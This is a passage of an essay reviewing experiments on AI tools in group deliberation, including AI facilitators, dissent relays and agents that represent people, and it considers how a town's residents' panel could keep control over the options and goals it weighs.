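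The reflector had instructions to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. It helped people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested looking it up. The people who wrote alone had the same three tasks on a page, so comparing the two groups shows what the conversation added.

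The team scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed from Habermas's theory. A message scores higher if, for example, its writer justifies a claim fully, treats counterarguments with respect or looks for common ground. Writing only "I'm against it" earns a low score. One participant scored high by granting that facial recognition has advantages, then arguing that searches under a warrant after a crime would achieve the same thing without watching everybody.

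Groups that had used the reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, which means that about 62 per cent of the reflector groups did better than the typical video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had written alone. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement. The reflector's gain came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the differences were 0.38 and 0.30. In the other 88 groups, the preparation made no difference and the discussions were poorer overall.

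Google's Gemma 4, the language model that had run the reflector, also scored the transcripts. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, and the agreement was good, which makes gross errors unlikely. But people who have just spent seven minutes with a chatbot may write a little more like one, conceding a point and then giving a reason, and the model might give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. Human coders who didn't know which groups had used the reflector could settle this by scoring all the transcripts.

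Compared with the people who watched the video, those who wrote alone rated their own understanding of the policy lower, but their opinions became slightly more extreme. This fits the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to justify themselves to others, and so collect arguments for their own side when nobody is there to object. The reflector may have provided some of the missing opposition. Its users reported slightly more empathy with their opponents, and a better grasp of their reasons, than the people who wrote alone. Most of the differences between conditions disappeared after the discussion, because everyone else caught up by talking to one another.

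The reflector seems to have brought some of the rethinking forward to a point where no other member could see it, which is awkward for anyone who values the meeting itself. About 30 per cent of its users shifted their opinion during the seven minutes before the discussion, against 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end, opinions in all three conditions had shifted about equally far, and the video watchers had shifted more during the discussion. If a resident gives up on the flats on Friday night, her neighbours won't know which argument moved her unless she tells them on Saturday. The better discussions suggest that people do tell one another a good deal.

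### Running the meeting

Groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which each member has different facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, an experiment first released in August 2025, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. With good facts scored 1, neutral facts 0 and bad facts −1, the ten facts about each city added up to 6 points for Eldoron, 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio. But the researchers gave each member only some of the facts, chosen so that Myloria led on every member's sheet, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2. A group that only compared first impressions would therefore agree on Myloria at once, even though Eldoron was the better choice.

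The 281 groups had no help, a single reminder to share what they knew, or a facilitator, which was either an untrained person or GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had seen the facts. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds and often called on people by name. Groups with the AI shared about three more of the thirty facts than groups with no help. All five members contributed something new in 61 per cent of the AI's groups, compared with 47 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 39 per cent of those with no help. Participants found the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing people out and summarising, but more distracting. Some were glad of the prompting, while one felt "singled out".

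Groups with the AI made no better decisions than groups without it. Eldoron, the better city, won in 23 per cent of groups with the AI and 31 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. In 63 per cent of the groups with the AI, members mentioned enough facts to put Eldoron ahead. Most of those groups still chose another city, probably because members had come to prefer Myloria while reading their own sheets.

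*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with better results. In it, 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a university post. GPT-5 followed the chat and wrote only when it judged that a message would help. It could summarise, prompt someone who had gone quiet, or speak up for a neglected candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It didn't know who the best candidate was. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the best candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did when it wrote to the whole group, and 26 of 46 did when it wrote to each member privately.

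It is unclear why only one of the two facilitators improved decisions. GPT-5 is the stronger model, and it could argue with members as well as track the discussion. Its task was also easier, because each member's sheet favoured a different candidate and somebody always had a reason to object, whereas in the city experiment all five members began with the same mistake.

Both tasks have a correct answer only because the researchers fixed in advance how much every fact should count. Nobody has done that for the rail yard, so the residents could pool everything they know about it and still disagree, partly about how much each fact should count. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help in such a case. Their measure of success is also less suited to the panel. A group counted as correct only if all three members agreed, and groups with the AI were far more likely to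 agree on somebody, right or wrong. Unanimity on the right person is a success in a hiring task with a known answer, but on the panel it could mean that the youth worker gave up sooner.

The finding about participation applies better here. The youth worker told the panel something that none of the six proposals reflected. A shyer person might have kept it to herself, and a facilitator that noticed her silence could have got her to say it. But the others might still have given it no weight, as the groups that chose Myloria show.

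### Arguing for the minority

People also keep quiet because speaking up could harm them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, recreated this with 96 Koreans in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' verdict. The groups had to promote a team leader and choose a contractor. The briefings steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the bold one.

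Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI that regularly questioned the majority's view. The other half had an AI that did this and could also take objections the junior sent it privately, reword them, and post them as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors could not tell that any of the AI's objections came from a person. The researchers expected the juniors to feel safer.

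The juniors felt less safe disagreeing when an AI took part. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of this safety averaged 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when the AI made only its own arguments and 3.17 when it also passed on their messages. Their rating of the whole experience rose from 3.79 without AI to 4.92 with the first kind of AI, but fell to 2.92 with the second. Each version had only twelve juniors, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the interviews make the pattern plausible. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and the juniors saw their own ideas ignored in this way.

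Among equals, an objection has force because somebody in the room holds it, and the relay took that away by having a machine voice the objection. When the youth worker says that teenagers need a place to go, her neighbours owe her some sort of reply, but they can move on to the next item when a machine says it. The independent AI did less harm because nobody's standing depended on how people treated it, and one junior said its dissent made her feel less alone. Neither version made much difference to who won, and the final decision followed the seniors about 80 per cent of the time.

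### Sending an agent instead

Some proposals have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget between four priorities in AI safety. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of ten when they took part in a discussion, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and then argued for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself.

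The "direct discussion" put one participant in a chat with four AI agents playing invented characters, so this result doesn't show a preference for talking to other people. When the researchers asked participants to compare being represented by an agent with an imagined discussion among humans, they split about evenly. The experiment does suggest that people lose something when an agent takes their place. Participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average when they argued for themselves and by 13.9 when an agent argued for them. The difference is small, but it is in the direction Lazar and Manuali would predict, since they think people change their views by meeting opposition in person.

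Agents can also upset equality between the people they represent. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 further discussions in which agents spoke for invented people, and measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its person wanted. If the person wanted shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ and the group settled on *g*₁ to *g*₄, the similarity is

100 − ½(|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|).

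Suppose a resident wants to split the rail yard budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent between four uses, and the agents settle on 25 percent for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. Agents got closer to their person's wishes when they were told to write more, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers, and when they spoke later in the round. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the four other models, and Mistral Large had less. Two residents with an equal claim to be heard could therefore have unequal influence because one of them told her agent not to give way, or paid for a better agent.

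The researchers first tried a more open task, in which agents drafted rules for governing swarms of AI systems. In 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed as soon as the procedure allowed, and the invented people they represented were easily satisfied. The team got lasting disagreement only after switching to a budget, where more for one priority means less for another. This is a bad sign for groups that want to work out their goals. If nobody has to give anything up, agents may approve a vague goal at once and never discover what it would commit them to.

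*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) provides direct evidence that AI agents agree too readily. In the task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers. Shao replayed 100 human groups' discussions of the task with AI agents, giving each agent one participant's initial answer.

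When every human member had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement. The agents standing in for them did so 85 per cent of the time on one setting of a DeepSeek model, and 96 per cent on a setting that let the model reason longer. Agreement did not indicate accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, so that the model could not recall the famous answer, 74 per cent of the groups on the longer-reasoning setting agreed on a wrong answer.

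Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which is closer to the rail yard question than a puzzle is. There the error ran the other way, and the agents stuck to their initial opinions more than the students had. With only 20 students in five groups, this is little more than a hint. But it means that a council that simulated its panel to save three weekends would not know whether the real residents would disagree more or less than the simulated ones.

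### Losing a vote

When a group settles its goals by vote, the losers have to live with the result. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for their willingness to accept the decision as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can help secure this consent.

The 181 participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and after each vote the researchers told them that the decision had gone against them. Before learning the result, some saw a map that placed other participants by how much an AI system predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on a person to hear that person describe their life, in a recording from an interview that an AI system had conducted.

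People who used the map trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77) than people who only voted and heard the result. They also thought other participants were more rational and more worthy of respect. Their opinions on the proposals did not measurably change, so they seem to have become slightly more willing to accept losing the vote without being persuaded. However, they were not clearly more curious about the other participants or more eager to talk to them. One participant said, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story."

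This looks promising for a town that can't get two thousand people into one room. The commenters could at least hear one another, which a ranked list doesn't allow. But listening to a recording isn't the same as talking with someone, and the experiment compared the map with almost nothing, so it can't show whether the map works better or worse than an hour's conversation.

No real vote had produced the decisions. The researchers wanted every participant to lose, so they fixed the results beforehand and chose which people appeared on each map to make the predicted support match. Participants still came to trust a decision more after seeing this selected evidence. A council that had already made up its mind could select real residents' voices in the same way, so we can't use this kind of trust to judge whether the losers had a fair hearing.

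### Who turns up

AI may also affect who takes part in deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) report a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read about six of twelve tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three assigned to AI and three to humans. When a task was assigned to AI, people expected a poorer discussion and were slightly less willing to take part, by about 0.15 standard deviations. They were particularly wary of letting AI summarise and organise arguments, which supporters usually think it does best, but rated it about the same as humans for checking facts.

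People with a high opinion of AI showed no such reluctance, and education and income made no clear difference to willingness in general. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore warn of a new divide in participation, between those who trust AI and those who don't. Their respondents were reacting to a description, and people who have used an AI mediator tend to like it, as the Habermas Machine's participants did. Germans' views may also have changed since the survey. But people invited to a citizens' assembly also decide whether to take part based on a description.

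Even a small effect could matter, because so few people accept such invitations. If the letter to residents mentions an AI system and the sceptics throw the letter away, the sixty people who come will be less likely than their neighbours to question the ranked list, even if the panel matches the town on age, sex and income.

### Does the skill fade?

A longer-term worry is that people who let machines deliberate for them will forget how. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, July 2026), the research institute DemocracyNext compares the seven abilities that deliberation needs (self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation) to muscles, which grow with exercise and waste away without it. An assembly is worth having partly because it exercises these abilities, so a tool that produces the same recommendations with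 less effort may still leave a society worse off.

The paper borrows a test from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, which is to take a tool away and see what people can still do. Someone who has trained on an abacus can do arithmetic without one, so the abacus strengthened the skill. If people do worse without the tool, it had been replacing the skill. By this test, a system that asks a resident what she values may well strengthen her ability to reflect, while an agent that argues for her probably won't. These judgments are uncertain because hardly anyone has run the test on tools for deliberation. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they have to reason deductively about whether a given tool will strengthen or replace a skill.

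There is direct evidence for part of the argument. Studies find that people who take part in citizens' assemblies become more tolerant of opposing views, trust their fellow citizens more and talk about politics more, and that some of these effects last. This suggests that practice helps. It doesn't show that the ability to deliberate fades without practice, and certainly not that an AI summary deprives people of the practice they need.

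The argument that AI erodes people's ability to deliberate relies on research into individuals, which links reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking. Similarly, clinicians became worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of AI support. I find the analogy weak for most citizens. Clinicians look for tumours every working week and have a lot of skill to lose. Most people will never sit on a citizens' assembly, and those who do may spend three weekends on it in a lifetime. AI could stop them from learning to deliberate there, but they have hardly any existing skill for it to erode.

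The analogy fits the staff much better. Facilitators and council officers regularly read consultation comments, group them and notice what is missing. After five years of receiving finished themes from a system, they might struggle to do this themselves or to tell when the system had done it badly. Facilitation is one of the seven abilities on DemocracyNext's list, and it seems the most likely to fade. Córdova and colleagues have a related fear that ordinary groups may lose the ability to organise themselves if they get used to a machine prompting quiet members and slowing down hasty ones.

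Every experiment with live groups described here lasted a single session, so none could detect a loss of this kind. A longer experiment would not be hard to design. Some groups could hold four discussions with the reflector or the facilitator and others four without, and then every group could hold a fifth without AI. If the groups that had used AI did worse in the fifth discussion, that would support DemocracyNext's claim.

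### Changes of goal

No study has yet measured whether groups that use AI still revise their goals by reasoning together. In the live experiments, the organisers set the choices in advance: a policy, three cities, three candidates or four budget headings. The participants were also mostly strangers, who typed to one another for a few minutes about a result that would not affect any of them.

The usual measures would not detect a change of goal. The Discourse Quality Index gives higher scores to people who give reasons and respect other people's. Sixty residents could score very well on it while politely discussing how many flats to build, without ever asking whether the yard should have flats at all. Counting facts or correct answers would not detect a change of goal either.

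The transcripts contain traces of such changes. One person in the reflector experiment, discussing work requirements for Medicaid, suggested that people who are ill or injured might do 10 to 15 hours of light volunteering instead. This is a small piece of specification, because it makes "people should contribute" more definite by addressing what could fairly be expected of someone who is ill. Nobody has measured how often people make such suggestions with and without AI, or how often other members take them up.

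To find out, researchers could ask each member before and after the discussion what the group should aim for and why. They could give some groups a ranked list of proposals, others the same list unranked, and the rest only an open question. Human coders could then look in the transcripts for the remark that came before each change of aim. In the rail yard case, the coders would check whether anybody answered the youth worker, and whether any resident who hadn't mentioned teenagers on the first Saturday cited them as a reason on the last.

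## Which arrangements keep the options in people's hands

The town can plan its panel without waiting for such a study. Residents' control over the options depends on organisers' choices, from the wording of the invitation to the final vote. Researchers have already tested some of these choices, though mostly on people working alone.

### The question and the software

The wording of the question affects whether a group can change its goals, so a cautious organiser would let residents rewrite the question in their first session. The Waves trial in Camden gave residents some of this control by using their answers to an open question about care to set the priorities for the smaller group. An open question takes longer to discuss, and some answers will concern things the council has no power to change.

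The people who design the software also frame the discussion, because they decide what participants can do with it. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes an attempt to share the design work with organisations that run or promote public deliberation. In five online workshops, 35 people from such organisations talked about where their work goes wrong. The researchers grouped the problems into four "points of struggle": hearing from everyone, understanding one another, showing how a process led to its result, and making deliberation work on a larger scale alongside existing institutions. They then wrote twelve stories about imaginary users, derived 121 software requirements from them and condensed these to 36.

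One story is about Alice, a teenager who feels ignored because of her age. Her software compares the agenda of a coming EU meeting with her group's discussion and suggests topics the group has missed. The youth worker needs the reverse comparison, showing topics that residents have raised but the agenda has missed. Co-design gives users a chance to ask for that. But the researchers drafted the stories before the organisations reviewed and merged them, so the first options still came from the researchers. De Liddo and colleagues also did not compare the resulting tools with ordinary ones, so their work is better evidence of what practitioners want than of what improves deliberation.

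### Residents' options before the machine's

Designers can make people think for themselves before they rely on a machine, for example by asking them to record a decision before they see its advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research showing that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI but makes the tools less convenient or satisfying to use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends the technique for decisions that aren't urgent. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of radiologists who judge a scan before the system shows its assessment.

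Asking members of a residents' panel to write down what they think the town lacks before they read the AI's plans would mainly protect their right to add options. Someone who has just read six finished plans may assume that her job is to choose one of them. If she has already written down her own ideas, she has something to compare the plans with.

However, people who decide first may settle on a favourite before they hear what the others know, as probably happened in the experiment on choosing a host city. It may therefore be wiser to ask residents for options and reasons but not for a favourite. That departs from the usual form of cognitive forcing, so the evidence for it is only indirect. It would also take perhaps half a day, and somebody would have to sort the rough, overlapping ideas it produced.

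### A list that stays open

In the setter model, the right to amend the officer's plan helped the councillors far more than the right to reject it. An open list protects the same right for residents, but only if late additions get the same treatment as the original six.

Equal treatment costs money, because an engineer or an AI system has to work out what each new plan would involve. The town could agree to estimate the cost of any option that six of the sixty residents support by the end of the second weekend. That rule would keep the work manageable, but it would also set the smallest group that can get an option costed, so the residents should at least know who chose the number.

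### Ranked, unranked or ranked several ways

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review which found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. This favours giving residents an unranked list with information about each plan. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment in which people selected job applicants with an AI dashboard. Participants who saw more condensed data spent less time on that part of the dashboard, and the paper recommends showing data in less condensed form. But a condensed display also takes less time to read, so the shorter time alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

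An unranked list has a price too. Residents who face thirty plans in no particular order may read the first five and stop. A compromise is to rank the plans under several sets of weights, which applies the idea of value-flexible ranking to a group. Take the earlier comparison, in which Plan A scored 3 + 6*w* and Plan B scored 6.5 − 0.5*w*, with *w* as the weight on housing:

| Weight on housing | Plan A | Plan B | First place |
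|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 6.35 | B |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | B |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 6.15 | A |

A resident who sees all three rows can tell that the order depends on how much weight housing gets, which gives her a reason to discuss that weight with her neighbours. Showing all three rows therefore helps keep the group's goals open to change. It won't stop people from choosing whichever weight puts their favourite first, and it can't help the youth worker until somebody adds a column for teenagers.

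Grouping options can hide some of them, just as ranking can. BCause, one of the platforms De Liddo and colleagues describe, lets users sort the same discussion into two to eight themes. The youth worker's idea might have its own heading if there are eight themes, but be hidden under "community facilities" if there are only two.

### Reasons, sources and deliberate friction

Residents need to see where a proposal came from before they can answer the reasons for it or trace the result to reasons they hold. BCause, an online discussion platform, can import a meeting transcript. A language model labels the questions, positions and arguments in the transcript, and a human curator corrects the labels before adding the labelled material to the discussion. Another model then groups similar arguments and writes policy recommendations, each linked to the passages behind it. A resident could follow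 a link and find that "improve evening provision" began as a remark about teenagers having to spend money. Checking the links takes time, and a single curator may miss what the model missed.

Explanations written by the system are less dependable than sources. In a study of 220 clinicians described by the EDPS, doctors chose worse antidepressant treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. Other researchers have found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and people have a reason to get it right. A fluent paragraph under each plan may therefore not make a town's residents more critical.

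Plain warnings about system errors have worked better. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who were told about possible errors checked the data more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision made no such difference. An organiser could warn residents by showing them a real case in which the system dropped or distorted a comment.

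Jovchevski and colleagues go further and propose building friction into the system. One of their tools, a reflection machine, questions users before they act on a recommendation. It might ask a resident who would lose if the flats went ahead, or what would have to be true for the park to be a better choice. They argue that a tool that only asks questions gives people less to defer to than a system that supplies answers.

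Their other tool is the defeater, a signal that gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as 200 comments asking for an indoor place for teenagers. An undercutting defeater presents evidence that the recommendation has a weak basis, such as the fact that hardly anyone under 25 sent in a comment. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better at countering automation bias. Undercutting defeaters may be more useful for goals, because evidence can show that a prediction of what residents want left some of them out, but not that a town is wrong to want flats.

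The case for both tools is still mostly theoretical. Jovchevski and colleagues report no trial of their own, and the closest test with groups is the reflector experiment, in which questions before a meeting improved the discussion that followed. They also accept that people under severe time pressure can't stop to reflect, that people who see the same questions every week may start clicking through them, and that too many defeaters could overload users or teach them to ignore the warnings. A panel that meets for three weekends has time to reflect, so the greater risk for the residents is probably overload. For the council staff, who use the system all year, it is probably that they start clicking through the questions.

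### The objective and the final decision

Someone has to give the system an objective to rank the options by, and whoever can change that objective has more influence than any single resident. For residents to have equal standing, they must therefore be able to see the objective, replace it and have the options ranked again. This may take a morning, and if they can't agree on a new objective, they could ask for a separate list for each one proposed.

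Letting a responsible official set the objective is quicker, but officials tend to share their employer's aims. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with one without that feature. The professionals did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations, and generally put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A planning officer whose department needs the income from land sales may likewise see nothing odd in ranking options by return on land. The remedies the EDPS discusses include sharing oversight among several people and rotating the job.

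People usually want to keep the final decision. Many of the 289 American adults in Wheeler and colleagues' survey were content to let an AI agent do much of a task as long as a person stayed involved or made the final decision. The survey covered matters such as travel, health and personal finance, not public decisions. A final human vote takes little effort and protects equal standing, but it guarantees less than people may expect.

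The EDPS paper lists about a dozen reassuring assumptions about human oversight and gives cases in which they failed. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had too little time and training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Spain, an audit found that in 95 per cent of cases police officers followed a system's assessment of the risk of domestic violence. The system may often have been right, so the figure doesn't prove that officers deferred blindly, but it leaves unclear what their review added.

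The EDPS says that for human oversight to work, people need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system, real authority to overrule it and the right intentions. It says they also need guidance on what counts as a good decision when a task has no objectively correct answer. Such guidance is sensible for an official who handles complaints, but the main job of residents on a panel about goals is to work out what counts as a good decision, and guidance that settled this in advance would replace their deliberation.

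### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand, overrule and stop them, and can stay alert to automation bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first.

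The act probably doesn't cover the rail yard system. Its list of sensitive uses includes AI meant to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as covering systems that are specifically intended for that purpose and whose output people see directly. Local referendums count, as do voter advice applications, which match people with parties. The examples don't include tools for deliberation, and sixty residents advising a council are not voting in an election or referendum. The act's rules on dispute resolution also don't cover AI that assists mediators when the outcome is voluntary or non-binding.

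The answer could change if the council held a local referendum on the plans and used the system to tell each voter which plan best fitted her views. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the classification depends on a system's purpose, not on whether a person is involved. Adding human oversight therefore wouldn't bring the town's system under the act or take a high-risk system out of it.

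The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, had earlier complained that the focus on intent leaves out too many systems. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, published in September 2026, EPD welcomed the draft's detailed examples but asked for clearer rules on general-purpose chatbots. It expected the final guidelines by the end of the year. Intent is an awkward test because a ranked list can determine what a town builds even if nobody meant to influence a vote.

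Full compliance with Article 14 would not settle most of the choices in this section. Overseers may be able to stop a system at any moment and still receive a closed list of options, ranked by a measure they never discussed.

### The rail yard twice

Suppose the town sends its panel of sixty residents the ranked list of six plans a week before they first meet. The flats are at the top, with a note that 61 per cent of the town will probably support them. On Saturday the facilitator asks what the residents think of the plans. The youth worker says that none of them gives teenagers anywhere to go, and the facilitator writes this under "other issues". The next weekend, an architect and a housing officer answer questions about the flats. On the third weekend, somebody suggests a hall, but nobody knows what it would cost. The flats win by 41 votes to 19, and the report mentions teenagers in an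 appendix. The council has a costed plan on time, and most residents are satisfied.

Now suppose the same people start with their own options. The invitation asks what is missing from life in the town and whether the yard could help. Each resident writes up to two answers alone, without voting, and then explains them to a table of ten. The system groups the answers but keeps the original wording attached, and two residents separately check whether the grouping has lost anything. Everyone sees the machine's six plans only after these checks. The plans are unranked and labelled as the machine's.

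The youth worker's idea is on the list from the first morning. Her neighbours question her about it, as before, and learn that a room with a roof and lights would do. A retired builder says that the ground floor of the flats could hold one. The system estimates how this would affect the rents, and the residents look at the plans under several sets of weights, one of which includes a score for teenagers. On the last afternoon they can vote for any plan or for none. The flats win again, this time with an evening room on the ground floor and nine fewer homes.

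The second version needs an extra day, more reading and more of an engineer's time. Some families will not get a home that they would have got under the first version. The second version could also have ended with the same flats, if the residents had heard the youth worker out and decided that homes mattered more, but they would then have been able to tell her why.

### Checks for an observer

These endings are invented and prove nothing, so a council that tries the second version needs some way to tell whether it worked. An observer could begin by breaking the adopted plan into parts and counting how many came from residents. Counting whole plans would be too crude, because one plan can combine flats proposed by the machine with an evening room proposed by the youth worker. If the parts are the flats, the strip of park and the evening room, residents supplied one of the three in the second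 version and none in the first.

Tools such as BCause already keep the links needed for such a count, but De Liddo and colleagues do not report one, so the count is still a proposal. Some parts will come from both people and the machine. At an event in Brussels, 25 people in the audience pressed buttons to react to a panel of experts. A system detected their unease about using data from communities and drafted a question about whether this was ethical, which the facilitator then put to the panel. A low count isn't always a bad sign, since residents may have considered their own ideas properly and preferred the machine's.

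To test the effect of order, the council could shuffle the six plans separately for each resident and hold a private straw poll before any discussion. If order makes no difference, each resident's favourite has a one in six chance of being at the top of her list, however popular the plans are, so about ten of the sixty should choose the plan listed first. Sixteen or more would do so by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so a result that high would suggest position was swaying people. With only sixty residents, the test could easily miss a smaller effect.

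Researchers have tried versions of this check on language models and on people choosing films, but using it on a panel deciding its goals is only a proposal. Shuffling also tests only the effect of an option's position, so measuring the influence of the ranking itself would also require comparing ranked lists with unranked ones.

Auditors already measure how often people follow a system, as they did with the Spanish police. This measure is more informative if people record their own view first, because auditors can then separate those who already agreed with the system from those who switched to its answer. A council could also test its staff by adding a few invented comments to the two thousand real ones and seeing whether anyone notices when the system drops them. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. The council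 would have to remove the invented comments before residents saw the results.

The hardest thing to check is whether anyone changed a goal because of another resident's reason. An observer could use the same before-and-after questions and transcript search that would suit a research study, and also ask residents whose goals changed what persuaded them and who said it. This check, too, is only a proposal, and people often misremember why they changed their minds. Some may credit a neighbour with an argument they first read in the AI's summary. If several residents name the youth worker and the transcript shows them answering her, the observer has fairly good evidence that the panel did some of its own reasoning about goals.
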